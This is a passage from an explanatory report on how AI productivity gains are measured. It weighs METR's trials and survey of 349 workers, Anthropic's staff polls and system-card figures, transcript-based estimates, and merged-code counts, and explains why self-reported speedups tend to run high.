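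The other three methods do not require anyone to stop using AI. METR could study records of how developers use it, ask better survey questions and combine the answers with time-use studies, or test which tasks agents can complete on their own. Each avoids the refusals that made the second trial unreliable, but none directly measures how long the same work takes without AI. An agent that passes a test may still save a developer little time if its work needs careful checking.

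Bowley doubts that a practical controlled experiment is still possible now that everyone uses AI. Higher pay might persuade enough developers to take part, but those who have relied on agents for a year may be slower without them than they used to be. A trial would then measure what they would lose by giving up AI today, which could be more than they gained by adopting it.

One way around this is to compare AI tools with one another. METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI and compared a newer model with an older one. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes making a single estimate of how long each task in a set takes without AI, then timing people on those tasks with each new model. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI. If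 the no-AI estimates were double the true times, every measured speedup would also be doubled, but the comparison between models would still be valid.

### Estimating the time without AI from transcripts

Researchers can also have a language model read transcripts of people working with AI and estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. This method is cheap and covers tasks that developers would never submit to a trial, but the time without AI is a guess rather than a measurement.

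*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed for the work without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. It estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and put the time saved at about 80%, a speedup of 5x. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

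Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. They first reworded the question and found that the answers changed little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, so the estimates are consistent, though they could be consistently wrong. They then tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a work-tracking system, for which developers had recorded the actual times. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own, although Claude had only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. On a logarithmic scale, which also reflects how far apart the times are, the developers did considerably better, with a correlation of 0.67 against Claude's 0.46.

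Neither check shows that the 80% figure is right. A correlation measures whether longer estimates go with longer tasks, so doubling every estimate would double every speedup without changing the correlation. Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks. The checks also did not cover the estimates of time spent with AI, which matter just as much to the result.

The biggest gap in Tamkin and McCrory's estimates is the work people do after they leave the chat. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving is 80%. If checking and correcting the result takes another 27 minutes, the total is 45 minutes and the saving is 50%. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their estimates probably overstate the gains for this reason, and note that randomized trials have usually found smaller gains.

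They also calculate that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over ten years. METR objects that this assumes the time saved on work people bring to Claude would also be saved on all other work in the same category. For example, suppose someone spends ten hours a week writing documents, and AI does two of those hours' work five times faster, an 80% saving, but doesn't help with the rest. The total falls to 8.4 hours, a saving of 16%. Applying the 80% saving to the whole category would cut the total to two hours.

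METR (2026) used a similar method to analyze 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. METR instructed it to ignore failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. To measure the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once however many agents were running. This avoids having to divide a person's time among several agents, but it misses some work. For example, a person who reads an agent's output for half an hour without typing may be credited with only ten minutes.

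The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest speedup, 11.6x, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may save time, in which case trials that assign one task at a time will miss part of the gain. But people may also use extra agents for less important work.

METR compared 34 of the model's estimates with human ones. The model's were typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and most were higher. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, and all of their answers were below the model's estimates. Unlike in the first trial, the workers' own estimates were the lower ones, but nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

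METR treats these speedups as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff had become. They cover only work done with Claude Code, not meetings or the rest of the day, and they include work that nobody would have done by hand. In the largest speedup METR describes, 196x, a staff member sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job that GPT-5 estimated would take 13 hours without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests from its staff and found that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. These made up 47% of the estimated time the person concerned would have needed without AI. If such work were worth nothing, a 5x speedup would mean only about a 2.7x gain in value.

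Epoch AI, a research group, adapted METR's method to 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public repository for Codex. Three language models estimated how long each pull request would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of individual working days with at least 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The models' estimates agreed closely on which pull requests would take longest, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on how high the models' estimates run. Even the rise may partly reflect longer code or extra features.

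## Staff reports of speedups inside AI companies

An AI company can ask its own staff how much AI helps them. Staff often use new models before anyone outside the company can, and they can count work that leaves no transcript or pull request. Anthropic staff reported a gain of 1.5x in August 2025 and about 12x in late 2026, but the questions and respondents changed in between, so these figures do not form a single trend.

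| Source of the figure | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | Average 1.5x |
| Opus 4.5 system card, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
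| Poll, March 2026 | 130 staff on research teams | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median about 4x |
| Informal reports, late 2026 | Unspecified staff | Gain from internal models | About 12x |

Anthropic gives some of these as percentages. A 100% gain in productivity is twice the output, or 2x.

### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They estimated that 12 months earlier, the figures had been 28% and 20%.

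Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how Claude affected their productivity and offered a list of answers, such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The highest was more than 100%, which 14% of respondents chose. Calculating an average requires assigning a number to that answer, and using 300% instead of 110% would raise the average by about 27 percentage points. The survey could therefore show that most people reported modest gains, but not how large the biggest gains were.

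Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including interactive dashboards, small tools and cleanup. Suppose a worker's output rises from 100 units to 150. If Claude is involved in 59% of that output, and 27% of the Claude-assisted part is new, then about 24 units are new work and 126 are not. The gain would be 1.26x if the new work were worth nothing and 1.5x if it were worth as much as the rest. This assumes that staff were estimating shares of their output rather than their hours, which the questions did not specify. The 27% may also be too high, because people who did no new work had to choose 0–20%, the lowest available answer.

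Most of the reported gain came from doing more work, with a smaller share from saving time. Some staff said tasks took much longer with Claude because they had to clean up or understand its code, or because they now persisted with tasks they would once have abandoned.

Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question, and acknowledges that the lack of anonymity may have led people to exaggerate Claude's benefits. It also acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Just over half of the responses came from posts on the company's Slack channels. For the rest, Anthropic messaged 207 people on 20 teams, and 31% of them answered.

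Anthropic cites METR's 2025 trial as a reason for caution, but suggests that its own staff may have learned which tasks to give Claude. Staff said they did not give it work that depended on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Reliance on such knowledge is one of the likely causes of the slowdown METR found, so this could explain some of the difference between the staff reports and METR's result. But METR's developers could also work without AI whenever they liked, and they still misjudged how it affected their work.

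### The polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's next figures come from *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the company assesses whether each model could automate its AI R&D or dramatically speed it up. It used to rule this out with automated tests. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the limits of those tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a poll of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from its 30 heaviest Claude Code users.

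The 18 people spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI R&D tasks, took notes, and then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimated gain was 100% and the mean was 220%. If all 18 gave a number, the nine who reported at least 100% had an average gain above 340%, or more than 4.4 times their productivity without the model.

The description of the poll doesn't specify whether people were comparing Opus 4.5 with no AI or with the previous model. Most of them would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, the software the model uses to edit files and run commands. Anthropic infers that Claude Code contributed more to the gain than the model did.

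None of the 18 people polled thought Opus 4.5 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic had planned to treat the poll as evidence against automation if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median gain was below 3x. The results met both conditions. Staff later reported a median gain of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, which would have failed the second condition, although Anthropic had warned that these thresholds were new and likely to change.

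Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports estimates from 16 staff, ranging from 30% to 700%, or 1.3x to 8x. The median was again 100%, and the mean fell to 152%. In a group of 16, one person changing their answer from 700% to 100% lowers the mean by 37.5 percentage points, so the drop is not good evidence that the newer model helped less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure in a podcast interview that month. He thought coding models were providing a "total factor speed up" of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of AI progress, the weights Redwood Research uses would imply a labour speedup of about 1.4x to 1.6x. His figure could therefore be consistent with a 2x gain among the company's heaviest Claude Code users.

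### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a poll as small as the one for Opus 4.6, a single answer is 6% of the total.

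METR also objected to the conclusion Anthropic drew from the answers. It thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI might already be speeding up research substantially, even if no model can yet replace a researcher. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

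METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's tests had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating R&D in any of them.

Anthropic had used the survey to argue that its models were not too capable, so METR was not accusing staff of exaggerating their gains. But the survey was too small and too coarse to support that argument, and it is no better as evidence of a large speedup.

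Anthropic's experience suggests that staff answers depend on how the question is framed. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 staff whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

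### The 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known of these figures comes from the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives very large answers less influence than an ordinary mean does. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model.

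Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "productivity uplift" meant. It could mean the labour speedup, or the equivalent of having four times as many staff, or how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. A 4x labour speedup would be a much larger gain than 4x in either of the other senses.

A fourfold speedup is hard to reach because the work that used to take a 40-hour week, including any meetings and waiting that AI does not shorten, would have to fit into 10 hours. A company has the same problem if its fast workers depend on slower ones. Anthropic, for example, found that human code review had become a bottleneck once staff were producing more code.

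Greenblatt's own guess was a labour speedup of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought that well-informed Anthropic staff who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. These are also guesses, which Greenblatt describes as low-confidence and imprecise. Greenblatt, a knowledgeable outsider, found 4x implausible, but his guesses don't show that Anthropic's staff were wrong.

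If Greenblatt had believed the labour speedup was 4x, his median forecast for AI that can automate coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. He complained that Anthropic had published a number with such radical implications without disclosing the question asked or how long people had spent answering it. The company had also not released the model publicly, so outsiders had little other evidence.

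Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) answers part of this objection. It describes a March poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording is meant to exclude work that people do only because AI made it easy, so the answer is closer to a speedup on old tasks. It still differs from the labour speedup, because respondents could answer about their projects without considering the rest of their work.

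Anthropic expected the true gain in March to have been "somewhat lower" than 4x. It thought many respondents might not have considered the question's details carefully, and it cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. But it found the overall claim plausible, and concluded that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI. It pointed to a rise in merged code as support, but warned that the rise almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

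### What Anthropic concluded about its overall pace

In April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, even though its models had recently been improving faster. Anthropic measures their capabilities with AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. AECI was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the earlier period from the later one.

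Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify as causes. They said the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but could not publish the details. The evidence is also self-reported, so it depends on the researchers' judgment of what they would have achieved without AI, as estimates of speedups do. They may also have had reasons to give themselves more of the credit.

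The company estimated that the 4x gain less than doubled its overall pace, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt thinks a labour speedup of about 5x would be enough.

Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated. Still, this is one of the few times a company has compared its staff's impressions with a fuller account of what happened.

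In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic based its discussion on internal measures that combine staff estimates with data on AI use and output, rather than on a single poll figure as before. It kept most of this private for competitive reasons. The measures showed a "meaningful acceleration", mainly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgment, but it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace due to AI.

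By November, Anthropic's position had changed. Cotra quotes the company's statement, in a document filed before its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The July 2026 version of the policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and requires that AI be a plausible cause.

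### The reports of 12x

Cotra also mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now give them a gain of about 12x. This is the largest of the figures and the hardest to interpret, because the staff were not answering a set question. Some may have meant their whole job, and others only their coding or a good day.

Gains of this size do occur on single tasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8x to 12x. In another case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened otherwise,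 so Claude did not save the company four years of labor it would have paid for.

A labour speedup of 12x would be far harder to achieve. To do the old mix of work 12 times as fast, staff would have to fit a 40-hour week into 3 hours and 20 minutes, including all meetings and time spent waiting for experiments. They could come closer to this by giving up slow activities or by letting AI agents work on several projects at once. Cotra infers a labour speedup of roughly 10x from the measured pace of progress at Anthropic, and therefore takes the 12x figure seriously. The agreement is some evidence for 12x, but the inferred figure is very uncertain.

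### How much weight the reports deserve

Staff at AI companies can use models before the public can. When Anthropic polled its researchers about Mythos Preview in March, the model had not been released to the public, so no independent trial was possible. For this reason Redwood Research, which criticised the 4x figure, still considers the views of employees, managers and leaders one of the best available ways to estimate the labour speedup from unreleased models.

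Large speedups should also be easier to notice than small ones. The developers in METR's 2025 trial could not detect a 20% change in their own records, though they would clearly have noticed a fourfold difference. But Anthropic's staff may have few recent tasks done without AI to compare with, and their work has changed since they last worked without it.

Developers in METR's trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, which is too small an error to explain all of the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. If the staff overestimated by the same factor, their true speedup would be about 2.7x. For it to be as low as Greenblatt's 1.55x, they would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.6 or be answering a narrower question than the one he has in mind. A narrower question seems likely to account for much of the gap, because people asked about their projects may leave out the parts of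 the job that AI helps least. There is no good reason to treat 1.5 as a standard correction, though, because it comes from different people using older tools.

Staff polled about Mythos Preview listed many weaknesses, including poor judgment, trouble with ambiguous week-long tasks, and failure to check its own work. However, their employer sells the product they were rating, and beliefs about AI may affect the answers in either direction. In METR's survey (2026), which asked about value as well as speed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates.

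Greenblatt would prefer to hear from employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them for some time, even if they are not typical of the company. This would reduce confusion about what a number means, but it would also select people interested in forecasting AI, who may already hold strong views about how fast it is progressing. Asking a large sample and a small, well-briefed group the same question would show how much the briefing matters.

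Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to find and less detailed. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had increased the company's engineering velocity by about 10%. His estimate covered Google as a whole and provides little evidence about researchers at DeepMind. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's analysis of the public Codex repository relies on estimates by language models rather than staff. Greenblatt suggests that an outside organization conduct a standardized survey of staff, managers and leaders at all the AI companies.

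## METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers at many organizations about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. It asked about value in three ways, partly to check whether the answers were consistent.

### Who answered

The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI to program for 19 months, and used AI agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

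METR found most of the 349 respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its staff's professional contacts. Some were METR employees. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the respondents, an average of $200 each.

The survey's response rate was 2%, so the people who answered could be very different from those who didn't. METR suggests respondents may have thought about the topic more than most, or have unusual views on using AI. The survey therefore gives a better picture of what engaged users believe than of what technical workers in general believe.

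### The four questions

One question was about speed and three were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

| What METR asked, in plain words | Answer equivalent to a 2x gain |
|---|---|
| Speed: how much longer would your tasks have taken without AI? | Twice as long |
| Months: how long would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | Two months |
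| Fraction: how much of the value you deliver now could you produce if you lost AI? | Half |
| Copies: how many people just like you, but without AI, would your team need to replace you? | Two, or more if they lose time coordinating |

METR prefers the value questions because they come closer to measuring how much more each person contributes to AI R&D. But it acknowledges that value is harder to judge than time. A worker may know roughly how long a dashboard would take to build by hand without knowing what it is worth to the team.

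In the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, one of the weekly newsletter's two writers doubts that individual productivity means much inside a company. The value of a person's work also depends on what colleagues do with it. A developer who writes code faster may leave more for others to review and fix, and may never see that extra work.

### What people reported

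The median speedup was 3x, while median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Answers to the fraction question were the lowest, averaging 1.6x according to the Financial Times.

METR intended the months and fraction questions to be equivalent and was surprised that the answers disagreed. The fraction question's scale may be part of the reason. To report a 10x gain, respondents have to say they could produce only a tenth of their current value without AI, which skilled workers may be reluctant to do. Answering 70% instead of 50% may also feel like a small change, but it lowers the reported gain from 2x to 1.43x.

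METR had also expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, because several people cannot divide up a job without some loss. The answers did not clearly show this. Respondents may not have thought through what replacing one worker with a team would be like, and METR thinks they might have given lower answers with more thought.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the past and the future. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The recalled figure is close to the 1.25x speedup that developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they had gained at about that time. METR thinks those developers hardly changed which tasks they did, so their gains in speed and value should have been similar. But their measured speedup was 0.84x, meaning that AI slowed them down. The similarity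 between the 1.3x and 1.25x estimates suggests that people reported much the same belief a year later, but it isn't evidence that the belief was accurate.

Reported gains fell in at least one other survey. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Saving ten hours in a 40-hour week means doing 50 hours' worth of work in 40, a speedup of 1.25x. By that measure, about three quarters of Atlassian's respondents had a speedup below 1.25x in 2026, while METR's median respondent reported 3x. The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show which is wrong.

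### Why the speedup was larger than the gain in value

METR expected people to report more speed than value because AI draws them to tasks that have become cheap but matter little, like the dashboard. A few hours of such work can dominate a person's answer about speed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't help with the other 90% of the week, the speedup for the whole week is

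$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

This is more than the survey's median, even if the website is worth very little.

METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. Respondents may do less of this work than METR thought, or may have left it out when they answered the speed question. They may also have been partly thinking about speed when METR asked about value, which METR believes is common. In that case, the value figures are too high as well.

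### Checking the answers

METR gave each response points for signs of poor quality, such as skipped questions or shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. A response also received points if the months and fraction questions implied gains that differed by a factor of two or more, or if one answer implied that AI helped and another that it hurt. METR removed the 10 of 359 responses that had more than five points. Only about a third of the responses had no flags, so the small number removed partly reflects a lenient cut-off. Most of the main results do not depend on the cut-off, although the median speedup can change.

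The answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated, which is about what METR expected from questions that ask for slightly different things.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. If pay matched the value of a person's output, and losing AI would cut that output by 29%, the gain from AI would be 1/0.71, or about 1.4x. That is at the bottom of the range from the value questions.

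METR regards this as weak support. Employers receive much of the benefit when their staff produce more, so workers whose output has doubled might sensibly refuse to give up half their pay. Others might pay to avoid tedious work even if AI saved them no time. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated these salaries from each person's employer and location. Respondents also had nothing at stake, so METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some people's AI tools for a month, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully.

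In its most direct check, METR looked at seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions did not match what it knew of AI agents' abilities. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

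None of the seven claims clearly held up, but METR chose them because they were extreme. If all seven people had reported no gain, the median of the 349 answers would hardly have changed. The check is a good reason to distrust claims of 10x but a much weaker reason to distrust claims of 2x. METR also warns that its own opinions could have influenced these judgments.

### The lower answers of METR's staff

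METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their gains, and have corrected their own estimates toward the truth.
- They know about the trial and have corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI would add the most value.

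METR leans slightly toward the first explanation but has little evidence for it. Under either of the first two, people would give lower answers after learning about the trial, so the survey cannot show whether they corrected their answers by the right amount or too much. Researchers could measure how much knowing about the trial changes answers by describing it to a random half of respondents before they answer. They would still have to measure the respondents' work to find out which half was more accurate.

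Selection could also explain the difference. METR staff were much more likely to respond than strangers who received an email, so the staff respondents should include a larger share of people with little enthusiasm for AI. If the strangers who replied were mostly enthusiasts, METR staff could seem pessimistic even if their views were ordinary.

Other differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. People reported larger gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups, and smaller gains if they spent less time coding. These differences would appear if the gains were real and came with use and practice, but also if liking AI made people use it more and rate it more highly.

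### Why consistent answers can be wrong

The value questions all depend on the same guess about how work would have gone without AI. People who believe AI has doubled their output will answer "two months", "half" and "two copies", whether or not they are right. Agreement between the answers shows that people understood the questions and hold a fairly stable opinion.

A data columnist who co-writes the newsletter tried the questions. The columnist estimated that matching a month's work without AI would have taken perhaps an extra week, and that losing AI would have left about 80% of the value. Both answers come to about 1.25x, and the columnist was pleased that they matched. But both included the same doubtful work, because the columnist thought that two of the five extra days had gone into additions that readers might not have missed. Counting only the other three days, in a month of 20 working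 days, gives a gain of 23/20, or 1.15x.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem if most people are wrong in the same direction. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot.

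| | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 2.29x |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 1.09x |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. Participants predicted well how long the work would take without AI, but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. On the easier tasks, people using AI were ten seconds slower than people working without it.

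Experience with AI made the error worse. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think that working alone would be faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than people had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no clear difference on easy ones.

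The size of these errors can't be generalized to software work, because a minute spent writing a prompt matters little in a job that takes all day. The source of the error also differs, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial knew how long their work took with AI but misjudged how long it would have taken without it. Still, both groups were too optimistic about AI, and neither would have found the mistake by comparing its own answers with each other.

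### Perceived and measured effects in other studies

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. They found 187 different markers, the things researchers measured or asked about to judge productivity and related outcomes, but a typical paper used only five or six. Even for task completion time, some papers used seconds, while others used a percentage or a rating on a scale.

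Because the results were so hard to combine, Wittig and colleagues counted how many were positive and how many were negative in the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity. Of the 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of the 77 objective results, 55% were positive and 14% negative.

These percentages do not show how much people overestimate. A gain of 2% counts the same as one of 200%, and the perceptions and measurements could come from different workers. Some papers contributed several results, so Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical test as exploratory. Question wording may also explain part of the difference. Someone who disagrees with the statement that AI improves their productivity may mean that it makes no difference or that it makes them less productive. METR's months question avoids this ambiguity, since someone whom AI slowed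 down could answer "less than a month".

*Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest effects it lists, with self-reports and vendors' figures at the top and independent measurements at the bottom. This gap compares only the extremes, and the studies measured different things. METR also points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so some of the gap between them could reflect real progress in the tools. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared perceived and measured effects for the same people on the same measure.

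Records sometimes match perceptions, at least about the direction of change. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of developers surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive. Logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for people who did not use AI. But more typing need not mean more useful work, and the amount that AI users typed may already have been changing at a different rate before they adopted AI.

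Workers can also report small savings. The Copilot survey in *Beyond the Commit* drew 2,989 responses at the bank BNY Mellon (the paper also gives a figure of 2,898). Most of the developers reported saving less than an hour a week, which is a speedup below 1.03x in a 40-hour week. The highest answer was "2+ hours", so developers with speedups of 1.05x and 3x would have given the same answer. The survey also did not cover the newer agents that many of METR's respondents used.

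Satisfaction with Copilot and reported time savings were only weakly correlated (0.34). More than 100 people said it saved them at least two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied. Both answers are self-reports, and the researchers could not reliably obtain objective usage data for all the engineers, so the accuracy of the reported hours is unknown.

Interviews with 11 of the bank's staff suggest how large time savings on some tasks can still leave only small savings overall. One developer said that test cases that could once take a day to write now took an hour. But a manager estimated that people improving existing code spend 70–80% of their time reading it and only 10–20% writing. If AI made the writing instantaneous and changed nothing else, the speedup on that work would be at most 1.25x.

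## Counts of merged code and shipped software

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic published both figures in June, in the same report as the poll in which research staff estimated a gain of about 4x. Unlike the poll, the code count does not depend on guesses about how the work would have gone without AI. But it counts lines, and converting lines into a labour speedup requires several assumptions.

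### The 8x and 80% figures

Lines of code merged per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5x the earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and 8x in the second.

The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low. If output is 8 times what it was and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what engineers used to merge (8 × 0.2). People who now mostly direct Claude are unlikely to be typing 60%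 more code. Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

Claude's share of the code is a poor guide to productivity. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still produces 100 but has Claude write 80 of them, Claude's share is 80% and the amount of code hasn't changed. The 8x figure, by contrast, might show a gain.

Anthropic warns that the rise in lines of code overstates the productivity gain because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. The company still takes the rise as a sign of acceleration, partly because it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

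Anthropic attributes the 8x to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is the ratio of total code per contributor, so the median contributor's increase could differ. Suppose ten engineers used to merge the same amount of code. One now runs many agents and merges 50 times as much, while the other nine merge 3.3 times as much. The average increase is about 8x, but the median is 3.3x.

### From 8x code to a labour speedup

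In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how large a labour speedup the 8x implies. The simplest version uses the Cobb–Douglas function, with code and all other work as the two inputs. If a researcher used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, code output rises by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, the labour speedup is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Kwa sets $\beta$ at one half, roughly the median of the values people say are reasonable. The labour speedup is then $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8x. This assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the speedup would be about 3.2x.

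The labour speedup depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. It is $8^{1/3}$, or 2x, if coding was a third of the job, and 4.3x if coding was 70%. Kwa admits to substantial uncertainty about this share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

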